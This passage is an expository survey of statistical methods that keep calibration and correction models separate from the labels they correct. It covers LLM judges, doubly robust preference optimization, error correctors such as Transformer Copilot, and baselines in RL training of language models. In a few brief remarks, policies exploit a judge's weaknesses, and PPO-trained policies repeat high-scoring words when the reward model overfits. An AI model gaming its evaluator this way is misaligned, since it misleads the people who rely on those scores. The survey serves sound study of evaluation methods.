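Zrnic and Candès tested their method, cross-prediction, by estimating the share of the Amazon rainforest lost between 2000 and 2015. Satellite images cover the whole forest, but reliable labels come from visits on the ground. They used 319, 638 or 957 labels and repeated the analysis over 100 random divisions of the data, aiming for intervals that contain the true share 90% of the time. They report that cross-prediction's intervals were valid and narrower than those from a single split or from the labels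 alone. The intervals also varied less from one division to the next, since a single split adds randomness to the result.

*Semi-Supervised Learning via Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference for Wireless Systems* (2024) notes that this approach requires K extra rounds of training. That hardly matters for the decision trees in the Amazon study, but a judge that is a large language model would need ten fine-tuning runs and 100,000 verdicts instead of 10,000. Leaving the judge unchanged and using the labels only to fit a simple curve that converts its scores into expected human ratings would take less computation.

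### A calibrated judge in Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, took this cheaper route. They started from 5,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website for chatting with anonymous models, and kept the 4,961 that had complete data for all five of the policies they compared:

- a base policy, Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters
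- a clone of the base policy with a different random seed
- a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters
- the base model with different standing instructions
- a deliberately unhelpful policy that gave confusing, low-quality responses

The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. Scores from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, replaced human labels. This let Landesberg and Narayan label every response and check the estimates against a known answer, but that answer is GPT-5's score, so any mistake both OpenAI models share counts as correct.

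Landesberg and Narayan calibrate the judge by isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the judge's score rises. If responses that the judge scores at 0.9 have an average label of 0.75, the curve converts 0.9 to 0.75. The judge is never given the labels, so only the curve can overfit to them. To prevent this, they divide the labelled responses into folds, keep responses to the same prompt together, and calculate each response's error from a curve fitted without its prompt. They calculate the main average from a curve fitted to all the labels.

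The separation matters here because an isotonic curve's errors on the labels it was fitted to always average exactly zero. A correction computed from those same labels would therefore be zero whatever the labels were, as it is for a judge that has memorized them. The harm would be smaller than with memorization, because the curve cannot fall and so cannot follow each label individually.

Landesberg and Narayan measured coverage over 50 random repetitions of each setting. The ranges in this table span eight combinations of sample size and share of responses labelled.

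| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0% |
| Calibrated scores, treating the curve as known | 15–52% |
| Calibrated scores, allowing for uncertainty in the curve | 70–89% |
| Calibrated scores, with out-of-fold correction and bootstrap | 93–99% |

The raw scores give the wrong estimate because the judge's scale differs from GPT-5's, and grading more responses only narrows the interval around that estimate. Calibration corrects the scale, but when only 5% of responses have labels, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the calibration curve. Ordinary standard errors omit this uncertainty, but the bootstrap includes it by resampling the data up to 2,000 times and refitting the curve each time.

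The last row differs from the one above it by adding both the out-of-fold correction and the bootstrap, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping the labels separate. It is good evidence that a calibrated judge can give valid intervals, but weaker evidence about the effect of cross-fitting.

These coverage figures also exclude the unhelpful policy, which Landesberg and Narayan included to make calibration fail. They fitted the calibration curve to the base policy's responses and checked the curve's average error on each of the other four policies. The clone, the larger model and the policy with different instructions all passed. On the unhelpful policy, the calibrated scores were too high by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

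Cross-fitting could not have caught this, because every fold contained only responses from the base policy. Labels on the unhelpful policy's own responses exposed the problem. Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting 50 to 200 such labels for each policy, and refitting the curve or declining to report a score if the average error is clearly not zero. A policy could still pass this check if the judge overrated some of its responses and underrated others by the same amount. The unhelpful policy was also easy to detect. None of the five policies had been trained against the judge, and a policy that had been might exploit the judge's weaknesses while staying close to the base policy in other ways.

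### Labels from one policy applied to another

Labelling every policy separately is expensive, so developers have a reason to reuse one set of labels. Whether that works depends on what differs between the policies and on the form of the correction.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, an older method from 1978, uses the labels to find two rates: the share of good answers that the judge passes and the share of bad answers that it passes. It then calculates:

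θ̂ = (judge's pass rate − pass rate on bad answers) / (pass rate on good answers − pass rate on bad answers)

For the judge in the earlier example, this is (0.75 − 0.45) / (0.95 − 0.45) = 60%, the same as subtracting 15 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that when the labels do come from the policy under evaluation, prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples. The two methods part ways when a developer applies the old labels to a new policy:

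| How the new policy differs | True pass rate | Judge's pass rate | Subtracting 15 points | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It gives fewer good answers | 40% | 65% | 50% | 40% |
| Its bad answers are more convincing, and the judge passes 60% of them | 60% | 81% | 66% | 72% |

In the first row, the judge is as accurate on good answers and on bad answers as it was before, so the two rates still apply and the Rogan–Gladen correction is exact. Landesberg and Narayan found the same pattern on 9,999 preference pairs. When they changed the balance of wins and losses in the calibration data, their own method was off by as much as 0.14, while the average bias of Rogan–Gladen stayed below 0.007.

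In the second row, the judge's behaviour has changed, and Rogan–Gladen produces a larger error than the simple subtraction. It divides the 6-point rise in the judge's pass rate by 0.5, giving a 12-point error. The divisor is Youden's J, the difference between the judge's pass rates on good and bad answers. A weaker judge has a smaller J, so dividing by it magnifies any mismatch more.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined this risk on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, J was 0.38 for one policy and 0.09 for the other, so no single calibration could suit both. In one biology comparison, a shared calibration confidently ranked the better policy below the worse one. In simulations with a large enough gap in J, correcting with a shared calibration was less accurate than not correcting.

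Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each policy before sharing labels between them, which reduces the savings from sharing. These errors come from the change of policy, so keeping the shared labels out of the judge's training data would not prevent them.

### Doubly robust preference optimization

A prediction plus an average of observed errors can also serve as a training objective. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, start from ordinary preference data, in which people compare two responses from a reference policy. They want to train a new policy whose responses people would prefer to the reference policy's. For each comparison in the data, their estimate of how often that happens is:

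½[g(y, Y₁) + g(y, Y₂)] + ½(w₁ − w₂)(Z − g(Y₁, Y₂))

- Y₁ and Y₂ are the two responses that people compared, and y is a response from the new policy to the same prompt.
- g(a, b) is a preference model's predicted probability that people prefer a to b.
- Z is 1 if people preferred Y₁ and 0 if they preferred Y₂.
- w₁ is the new policy's probability of writing Y₁ divided by the reference policy's, and w₂ is the same ratio for Y₂.

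The first part relies on the preference model alone. The second is a correction term that weights each observed error by its relevance to the new policy. Suppose the new policy is three times as likely as the reference policy to write Y₁ and equally likely to write Y₂. The preference model gave Y₁ a 60% chance of being chosen, and people chose it, so the error is 0.4. The correction is ½ × (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.4. The estimate rises because a response that the new policy favours was better than the model predicted.

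This estimator is doubly robust, so it approaches the truth as data accumulate if either the preference model or the reference policy's probabilities are right. If the preference model is right, its errors average zero and the weights do not matter. If the reference policy's probabilities are right, the weighted errors add up to the preference model's mistake on the new policy's responses and cancel it. When both are slightly wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of the two errors, as with the Neyman-orthogonal estimate of a treatment effect. Standard RLHF lacks this protection, and the corresponding bound includes the reward model's full error.

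Both halves of the argument assume that g has not learned from the labels Z. If g had memorized them, it might give Y₁ a 99% chance in the example, and the correction would fall from 0.4 to 0.01. The policy would then train on the preference model's predictions almost uncorrected.

In their proofs, Xu and colleagues assume that the preference model and the estimated reference policy are independent of the dataset. They call this condition mild and mention cross-fitting as a way to meet it when both come from the same data. For their experiments, they report no cross-fitting and no split between the data for the preference model and the data for the policy, only a split between training and evaluation. In the dialogue experiment, they trained all the preference models on the same dataset from the same base model so that no method had extra information.

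Short training may have limited the memorization. Xu and colleagues trained dialogue reward models for one, two and three passes through the data and kept those trained for one pass. They found that proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF, tended to produce a policy that repeated high-scoring words when the reward model overfitted. Stopping early reduces overfitting, as the older limits on a nuisance model's complexity do, but it does not provide the independence that the proofs assume.

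To test double robustness, Xu and colleagues used film reviews, with an automatic sentiment classifier supplying the preferences. They estimated how often a trained policy would beat its reference policy, where the true answer was 68.1%. These are the typical errors (root mean squared) with a base model of 7 billion parameters:

| Preference model | Reference policy | 500 comparisons | 3,000 comparisons |
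|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Wrong | Right | 15.8 points | 12.9 points |
| Right | Wrong | 25.9 points | 9.2 points |
| Wrong | Wrong | 51.5 points | 21.4 points |

Getting one component right is clearly better than getting none right. But when the preference model is wrong, the error barely falls after 2,000 comparisons, although in theory it should shrink to zero. This is probably because Xu and colleagues cap the weights to stop a few comparisons from dominating, and capped weights no longer fully cancel the preference model's mistake.

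The experiment cannot show what shared labels would do, because neither preference model was trained on the comparisons used to correct it. The right model was the sentiment classifier itself, and the wrong one produced random numbers.

In training, the method did well against its competitors, many of them versions of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4o mini preferred the doubly robust policy's output to that of seven DPO variants in 57.5% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the variant. On dialogue, the version with an ordinary reward model beat PPO 57% of the time and roughly tied with DPO. The policies had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

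### An orthogonalized learner with an unknown link

Standard reward models use a fixed formula to convert the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. A one-point lead, for example, always gives 73%. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) calls this formula the link and treats it as unknown. If people's choices depend on score differences in some other way, a fixed link distorts the rewards that training infers from those choices.

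The orthogonalized version of Kallus's method scores each response without a separate preference model, using how much more likely the policy is than the reference policy to write it. The method groups comparisons with similar score differences and calculates how often people preferred the second response in each group. This produces a curve, ĝ, that replaces the fixed formula. The curve is a nuisance model. Under Kallus's conditions, the policy's error depends on the square of the curve's error or on similarly small products, so a moderately accurate curve is enough.

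Differentiating the objective shows that each comparison moves the policy in proportion to Z − ĝ, the human choice minus the curve's prediction. The same error appears in doubly robust preference optimization, but there it enters through an added correction term. If the curve passed through every choice, these differences would all be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the data.

Kallus's convergence rates assume that the curve comes from independent data. When the same comparisons must be used both to fit the curve and to train the policy, Kallus recommends leaving each one out of its own prediction, which is cross-fitting with one observation per fold. A simulated experiment did this. An experiment with the language model Qwen3 kept up to 4,096 recent comparisons in memory and added each batch only after the policy had learned from it. A comparison is therefore absent from the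 curve on its first use, but on a later pass its earlier entry could still be in memory. With thousands of entries, that one would usually carry well under 1% of the weight. These precautions separate the curve from the comparison it is scoring, but the policy and the curve still learn from the same pool of human choices.

The simulation used 1,000 comparisons and 1,000 repetitions. All the methods did well when the standard link was correct. As the true link moved away from it, DPO's results got worse, and the orthogonalized method did best throughout. The Qwen3 experiment used a 0.6-billion-parameter policy, 5,000 prompts and only four repetitions, with a reward model generating the preferences. DPO again fell behind under the wrong link, but the orthogonalized method was noisier than in the simulation, and a simpler variant that ranks pairs of comparisons was more stable. Kallus describes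 this experiment as small and treats its results as qualitative.

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Kallus trained the same policy twice, once with shared labels and once with separate ones, so the harm from sharing labels in their methods remains unmeasured. It is probably greater for Xu and colleagues, because their preference model is a language model with enough capacity to memorize individual choices, while Kallus's curve depends on a single number and averages over thousands of comparisons.

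## Correction models trained on another model's training errors

A correction term is a single average, but a second model can learn to predict the first model's error on each input. A developer can then add the predicted error to the first model's output. This second model, called a corrector, learns from examples of the first model's mistakes. The easiest source of examples is the first model's own training data, where the right answers are already known. But reusing those labels can shrink the errors in the examples to zero, just as it can shrink a correction term to zero.

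### How much error remains in the training data

For ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear regression, we can calculate the shrinkage exactly. Suppose a regression has p coefficients and n data points, the true relationship is linear, and each outcome includes random noise with variance σ². Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, give results from which two formulas follow. The one for new data assumes normally distributed inputs:

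mean squared error on the training data = σ²(1 − p/n)

mean squared error on new data = σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1))

In least-squares regression with 200 points, 100 coefficients and normally distributed inputs, the expected squared error is 0.5σ² on the training data and about 2.0σ² on new data, where σ² is the noise variance. A corrector trained on the training errors would therefore learn from squared errors about a quarter the size of those it has to repair. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) shows that for large samples the gap is the same for many other kinds of input, though inputs with frequent extreme values can make it larger.

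The shrinkage comes from each point's influence on its own prediction, called its leverage, h. If raising one worker's recorded wage by $1 raises the model's prediction for that worker by 50 cents, h is 0.5. The average leverage is p/n, which is also 0.5 here. For least squares, the error on a point when it is left out of the fitting is exactly its training error divided by 1 − h. So if a model fitted without this worker overstates the wage by $4, a model fitted with the worker overstates it by $2.

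Training errors differ from errors on new data in more than size. Half of the 2.0σ² error on new data is noise in the new outcomes, which no corrector can predict. The other half comes from errors in the estimated coefficients. If the noise is normally distributed, the training errors are statistically independent of the coefficient errors, so they contain no information about them. Leaving out one point at a time doesn't help, since it only rescales the training errors.

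A corrector can help when the first model has a systematic flaw, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. The training errors then contain a pattern, but a leverage of 0.5 halves its size, so a corrector that learned it perfectly would make about half the correction needed.

Patil and colleagues note that only some models that fit every training point exactly also predict new data well. These models all have zero training error, so a corrector trained only on their training errors could not tell them apart.

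### Stacking and ordered boosting

Older machine learning methods avoid the problem by holding data out. *Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992) introduced stacking, in which a second-level model learns to combine the predictions of several first-level models. The second-level model trains on their out-of-fold predictions, which come from cross-fitting with one data point in each fold. The developer then refits the first-level models on all the data.

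*pystacked* (2022), a paper on stacking software for the statistics package Stata, explains that without held-out predictions, stacking would give more weight to models that overfit. A model that had memorized its training data would make no errors on that data, so stacking could minimize error by giving that model all the weight.

Wolpert also describes a version with only one first-level model. A second model learns to predict the first model's held-out errors, and the developer adds the predicted error, "or a fraction thereof", to the first model's output. In one of the paper's two experiments, stacking improved a single surface-fitting program.

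Gradient boosting uses a whole chain of correctors. It fits a small decision tree to the data, fits another tree to the first one's errors, adds the two predictions together, and continues in this way. Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017), in *CatBoost*, point out that standard versions calculate the errors on the same examples that built the earlier trees. They work out the resulting bias for a simple case:

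y = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and y contains no noise. The first tree uses x₁ and the second uses x₂. If each tree has its own sample, the combined prediction is almost exactly right on average. If both use the same n examples, it is off on average by:

−c₂(x₂ − ½)/(n − 1)

Suppose c₂ is 10. Changing x₂ from 0 to 1 should then raise the average prediction by 10, but the increase is 9.5 with 21 examples and 9.99 with 1,001. The first tree predicts group averages, and each average includes the example's own outcome, so the errors left for the second tree are slightly too small. The bias is tiny in the larger sample because a tree with only two groups can memorize very little of it.

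Ordered boosting puts the training examples in a random order and calculates each error with a model trained only on earlier examples, so no example's error comes from a model trained on it. For instance, the error for the 100th example comes from a model trained on the first 99. Doing this in full would require training as many models as there are examples, so the CatBoost software uses an approximation that needs less computation. CatBoost outperformed other boosting software on a variety of datasets, but it also handles categorical data such as user IDs in a new way, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from ordering.

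Prokhorenkova and colleagues also show that a statistic computed from every example but one can reveal the label of the one left out. Suppose six of ten answers are good, and for each answer a developer gives the second model the share of good answers among the other nine. That share is 5/9 for every good answer and 6/9 for every bad one. The second model can recover all ten labels from these fractions without learning anything about the answers.

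### Errors logged during fine-tuning in Transformer Copilot

Zou, Ban and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Copilot*, seem to break the rule that a corrector needs held-out errors. Their correction model, the Copilot, learns from mistakes that a language model makes on its own fine-tuning data. (They call the model being corrected the Pilot; here it is the policy.)

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. The fine-tuning data show which token is correct. At each training step, before updating the policy's weights, Zou and colleagues record three things in what they call the Mistake Log:

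- the input
- the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers that its layers compute on the way to a prediction
- the error p − p̂ for every possible token, where p̂ is the policy's probability and p is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others

Suppose the policy gives the correct token 60%, one wrong token 30% and all the others 10% in total. The errors are +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. The Copilot learns to predict such errors from the input, the hidden states and the errors on earlier tokens. When the policy later answers a new question, the true errors are unknown, so the system adds the Copilot's prediction, f:

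p̃ = p̂ + λf

The number λ sets the strength of the correction and is usually 1. If the Copilot predicts errors of +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, the probability of the correct token rises from 60% to 90%. Wolpert's single-model version makes the same kind of correction, but its corrector learns only from held-out errors.

The Copilot improved average accuracy for every policy that Zou and colleagues tested on commonsense and arithmetic benchmarks, with relative gains of 2.0% to 34.5%. These are the average scores on four arithmetic benchmarks for three of Meta's Llama models, each with a Copilot of 1 billion parameters:

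| Policy | No Copilot | Copilot trained on the latest checkpoint only | Copilot trained on the full process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 44.3% | 46.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 59.7% | 61.1% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 65.9% | 66.5% | 67.8% |

The parameters added by a second network probably don't fully explain the improvement. A 3-billion-parameter policy with a Copilot of the same size scored 66.5%, slightly above the 8-billion-parameter policy alone.

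The method might work because of when errors are logged. On the first pass through the data, each error is logged before the policy trains on that example, so the error is out-of-sample, as in ordered boosting. But the Llama policies made three passes and some smaller policies made twelve, so about two-thirds of the Llama errors, and eleven-twelfths of the errors in the longer runs, came from examples the policy had already trained on.

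The Copilot also uses only the latest 128 training rounds, so by the end it learns only from the last pass. Early errors still have a disproportionate influence for their number, because training takes larger steps at the start. With the schedule used for the Llama models, roughly 60% of the Copilot's total step size falls in the first pass.

The Copilot in the table's middle column learned only from the policy's latest checkpoint, a saved copy of its weights, and not from earlier stages. It still gained 2.4, 1.4 and 0.6 points, which suggests that errors can remain useful after the policy has trained on the data. This may be because the policies had not memorized their data, since fine-tuning adjusted only about 1% of the Llama models' parameters and made only three passes. The full method gained 4.1, 3.5 and 1.9 points, so errors from earlier stages also seem to help, but perhaps only because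 they are more varied.

The best value of λ could also indicate whether the logged errors were too small. If they were, a developer would need a λ above 1 to magnify the Copilot's predictions. In the regression example, where training errors are half the size of held-out errors, the right λ would be about 2. Zou and colleagues tried values from 0.3 to 1 on two benchmarks with three policies, and 1 was best in five of the six cases. They tried nothing higher, so these results can't show whether the errors had shrunk.

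The paper also proves that a small enough λ reduces the expected squared error, provided that the Copilot predicts the policy's errors well enough. A Copilot that always predicted zero would narrowly fail this condition. The condition covers the whole data distribution, so it assumes that what the Copilot learned from the log also applies to new examples. The theorem does not show that the policy's errors on data it was fitted to are good enough for the Copilot to learn from.

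Zou and colleagues also attached a trained Copilot to new, separately trained policies of the same design. Accuracy on four benchmarks stayed within 0.6 points of the original pairing. The Copilot had evidently learned mistakes that such policies tend to share, not just mistakes specific to one training run. But the new policies used the same training settings, so the experiment did not test the effect of separate data.

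Recording errors early may explain part of the gain, but the ablations, which each remove or change one part of the method, do not isolate its effect. A direct test would train three identical Copilots on equal numbers of errors, one using errors from the first pass, one from the last pass and one from a policy that had never trained on the examples.

### Cross-fitted style correction in Lightning OPD 2.0

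Distillation trains one model to imitate another, called the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained writes the responses and the teacher scores every token in them, so the teacher acts as an overseer. *Lightning OPD 2.0* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) applies cross-fitting to these scores. The method collects one set of responses from the starting model and stores the teacher's scores before training begins.

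The scores can mislead when the starting model learned its habits from a different teacher. For each token, the disagreement is:

d = log-probability under the teacher − log-probability under the starting model

A negative d discourages the token. That is useful if the token begins a mistaken step in a calculation, but a negative d may only reflect a difference in wording. For example, suppose the starting model gives "Alternatively" a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 5%. Then d is about −1.4, and training discourages the word even if the reasoning is sound.

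Wu and colleagues assume that disagreements about style recur across unrelated responses, while disagreements about reasoning depend more on the problem. They estimate the recurring part as follows:

1. Divide the responses into five folds, keeping all responses to the same prompt in one fold.
2. Set one fold aside and use the other four to build two tables of average disagreement. One has an entry for each token. The other groups tokens by their position in the response and by how unlikely the starting model found them.
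3. Look up each token of the fold set aside in both tables and average the two values.
4. Subtract the result from d, and repeat for the other folds.

If the tables give −1.2 for "Alternatively" and −0.4 for its context, the estimate is −0.8. Subtracting it leaves about −0.6, so training discourages the word less strongly.

If the tables for one answer to a problem were built partly from another answer to the same problem, the method could wrongly treat reasoning about that problem as a general habit and remove it. The experiments had only one response per prompt, so the rule just kept all the tokens of a response together.

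Wu and colleagues tested the method on two starting models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a larger teacher from Alibaba's Qwen family. For the smaller model, ordinary Lightning OPD raised average accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics problems from 48.3% to 48.6%, while the corrected version raised it to 51.7%. For the larger model, the ordinary version left the average at 73.6%, while the corrected version raised it to 74.6%.

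They also built the tables without cross-fitting, so that each response contributed to its own correction. This comparison changes only the separation of the data, which the Transformer Copilot experiments never do. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions:

| Starting model | Benchmark | No style correction | In-sample tables | Cross-fitted tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | 59.6% | 62.7% | 63.5% |
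| 4 billion parameters | HMMT 2025 | 34.6% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| 8 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | 80.6% | 81.8% | 82.4% |
| 8 billion parameters | HMMT 2025 | 62.9% | 63.1% | 63.8% |

Cross-fitting did better in three comparisons and tied in the fourth, but never by more than 0.8 points. Each model attempted each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems 64 times, so 0.8 points is about 15 correct answers out of 1,920. There are no error bars or repeated training runs, so a difference this small could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues describe cross-fitting mainly as a safeguard.

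Cross-fitting should provide only a small benefit with such simple tables. The mathematics data contain about 17,000 prompts, so one response barely changes the average for a common word. But if a rare word appears in only one response, its in-sample average is its own disagreement, and subtracting that would remove much of the teacher's signal. The method limits this loss even without cross-fitting, because it pulls the averages for rare words towards the overall average.

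Wu and colleagues caution that excluding a response from its own estimate prevents self-fitting but does not show that the estimate represents style. Suppose the starting model often guesses an answer instead of deriving it, and the teacher consistently gives low probability to the words that introduce a guess. That disagreement would recur across prompts, so the tables would predict it and the method would subtract part of a useful correction.

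Comparing the new teacher's scores with those of the model that originally taught the 4-billion-parameter policy helps show what the method removes. The two teachers' probabilities differed by a factor of more than 2.7 on 8.1% of tokens before the correction and 3.9% afterwards. The correction therefore removes differences that came from changing teachers. However, the original teacher was a smaller model, and the new teacher may have been right in some of the cases where they differed. The higher benchmark scores suggest that the correction removed more harmful than useful disagreement, but they do not show that all the disagreement it removed was stylistic.

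## Critics that score the attempts they were trained on

A corrector uses another model's errors to repair that model's output. In reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward for a response, and the training signal is the difference between the actual reward and that prediction. If the critic has already learned from that response's reward, its prediction is too close to the actual reward, which makes the training signal too small.

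### Why the baseline must not depend on the response

Most reinforcement learning algorithms for language models estimate a policy gradient, the change in the policy's weights that raises the expected reward fastest. For one response y to a prompt x, the estimate is:

(R − b) × ∇ log π(y|x)

- R is the reward that the response earned.
- b is the baseline, which is a critic's prediction or some other estimate of the reward to expect.
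- R − b is the advantage.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest.

A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces noise. Suppose a policy has a single weight, the log-odds of a correct answer, and answers a question correctly 25% of the time. Then ∇ log π is 0.75 for a correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. With a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones and no baseline, the expected gradient is 0.25 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.1875. With a baseline of 0.25, correct answers contribute 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.75 and wrong ones 0.75 × (−0.25) × (−0.25), which also add up to 0.1875, but the standard deviation of the estimates from single responses is a third lower.

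The baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged if b × ∇ log π(y|x) averages zero. When b is the same whichever response the policy writes, it does:

Σ π(y|x) × b × ∇ log π(y|x) = b × Σ ∇π(y|x) = b × ∇1 = 0

The sum runs over all possible responses, whose probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. If b is random but independent of the response given the prompt, the same argument applies to its average.

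Suppose the baseline depends on the response, and let b(y) be its average value when the policy writes y. If the policy has a separate weight for each response, the baseline shifts the gradient for y by −π(y|x) × (b(y) − b̄), where b̄ is the average over all responses. These shifts are all zero only if b(y) is the same for every response. In a real network, many responses share the same weights, so the shifts could happen to cancel. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) therefore describes independence as sufficient but not necessary.

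Many critics make a new prediction before every token. The baseline for a token can then depend on the prompt and all earlier tokens, but not on that token, later ones or the final reward. This restriction is narrow, so the critic can still learn from the same prompts as the policy, from the policy's earlier responses, and even from the policy's own weights.

### Group means that include the response's own reward

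Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, does not use a critic. It samples n responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. That average includes each response's own reward, so the baseline depends on the response being scored. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, compares this to grading on a curve that includes your own score.

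We can calculate the effect exactly by separating response i's reward from the others:

group mean = R_i/n + (1 − 1/n) × (mean of the others)

R_i − group mean = (1 − 1/n) × (R_i − mean of the others)

The last bracket is the advantage under a leave-one-out baseline, which averages only the other responses' rewards. Lambert notes that leaving out the response's own reward keeps the gradient estimate exactly unbiased. With two responses that earn 1 and 0, the leave-one-out advantages are 1 and −1, while subtracting the group mean gives 0.5 and −0.5, which is half the size. With eight responses, using the group mean shrinks each advantage by an eighth.

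In the wage example, shrinking the estimate by a fifth was a serious error because the goal was to measure the size of the effect. Policy training depends mostly on the direction of the gradient, which stays the same if every advantage shrinks by the same factor. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) points out that the learning rate can compensate for that factor. With eight responses, raising the learning rate by about 14% restores the original step.

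The shrinkage's one side effect is to strengthen the penalty for drifting from the starting model relative to the reward. Lambert says that GRPO usually adds this penalty as a separate term in the training objective, so it doesn't shrink along with the advantages. With two responses per prompt, the effect on the balance is the same as doubling β. With eight, it is the same as raising β by a seventh, which a developer would probably not notice. *What Broke & Why* describes the benefit of switching to leave-one-out as "slightly cleaner, not different in kind."

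The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that dividing leave-one-out advantages by their own typical size gives the same values. The factor 1 − 1/n cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so using the group mean does not shrink the advantages in this version.

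Dividing by the standard deviation introduces a different bias, however, because the standard deviation also depends on the response's own reward, as *ViRA* (2026) notes. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it triples the advantages. If four are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing doubles them. Training therefore gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong. Omitting the division fixes this, but using a leave-one-out mean does not.

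### Learned critics that absorb rewards unevenly

If a baseline contains a fixed share s of the response's own reward and is otherwise independent of the response, the expected gradient is the correct one scaled by 1 − s. With a neural network critic, the share is not fixed, because the critic may memorize the reward of a distinctive response almost completely and that of an ordinary one hardly at all. This can change the direction of training.

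For example, suppose a policy solves a type of problem by method A half the time and by method B the other half. Method A works 60% of the time and B works 50%, so the correct baseline is 0.55. The average advantage is +0.05 for A and −0.05 for B, and training shifts the policy towards A. Now suppose the critic has partly memorized A's successes, perhaps because they look alike, and predicts 0.775 for each of them but still predicts 0.55 for every other attempt. The advantage of a success with A falls from 0.45 to 0.225, which lowers A's average advantage to −0.085. B's average is still −0.05, so training now shifts the policy towards B, the worse method.

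A critic that memorized every reward would stop the policy from learning. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), which introduced the usual way of calculating advantages from a critic, uses this extreme case to explain the order of its steps. In each iteration, the algorithm collects new attempts, calculates their advantages with the existing critic, updates the policy, and only then trains the critic on the new attempts. This is sample splitting by time, much like ordered boosting. It adds almost no work because reinforcement learning produces new attempts anyway, whereas K-fold cross-fitting would require several critics.

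Reversing the order is an easy mistake. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, found it in published code for controlling simulated robots, which fitted a baseline to a batch of attempts and then used it to score the same batch. They compared this code with corrected versions that fitted the baseline afterwards. The biased code did best on a simulated humanoid but was unstable on HalfCheetah, a simpler two-legged robot. An overfitted baseline biases the gradient but also makes it less noisy, and on the humanoid the reduction in noise seems to have mattered more than the bias.

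Correct ordering also doesn't protect against every error in the critic. The argument for independence assumes that the advantage is the full reward minus a baseline, but many algorithms reduce noise further by replacing part of the reward with the critic's later predictions. The critic's errors then bias the gradient regardless of the critic's training data, and they bias it more if a frozen critic's predictions replace the reward entirely. Again, a little bias can be worthwhile. When Venkatraman and colleagues replaced a small part of the reward with the critic's predictions on a set of reasoning puzzles, the policies earned clearly higher rewards, though the experiment used only two training runs per setting.

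### A baseline predicted from a second response

A critic can violate the condition without overfitting if its input includes the response it is supposed to be independent of. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, had to avoid this in POISE, a method that predicts rewards from the policy's own hidden states. These states contain clues about how hard a question is and whether the answer is right. POISE makes the prediction with a linear regression, which takes far less compute than training a second language model as a critic.

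The most useful information for predicting whether an answer is correct comes from late in the response. Suppose the regression learned to recognize correct answers, predicting 0.9 for a correct answer that looks right and 0.2 for a correct answer that looks wrong. If it scored each response from that response's own hidden states, the first answer would get an advantage of 0.1 and the second 0.8. Training would then favour correct answers whose hidden states resemble those of wrong answers.

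POISE therefore samples two independent responses to each prompt, and works as follows:

1. Calculate the baseline for response 1 from the hidden states of response 2, and the baseline for response 2 from those of response 1.
2. Subtract these baselines from the rewards and update the policy.
3. Train the regression to predict each response's reward from the other response's states, using the new pairs and a store of recent ones.

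The second response still shows how difficult the question is for the policy, but given the prompt, it is independent of the response being scored. The regression also never uses rewards from the current batch to calculate that batch's baselines. POISE therefore meets the condition even though it shares almost everything with the policy, including its weights.

Choi and colleagues trained two models on 92,000 questions in six areas, including mathematics, code and science. These are the averages over 17 benchmarks. DAPO is an improved version of GRPO, and PPO used a separate critic as large as the policy:

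| Method | Responses per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| PPO with a separate critic | 1 | 57.2 | 49.3 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

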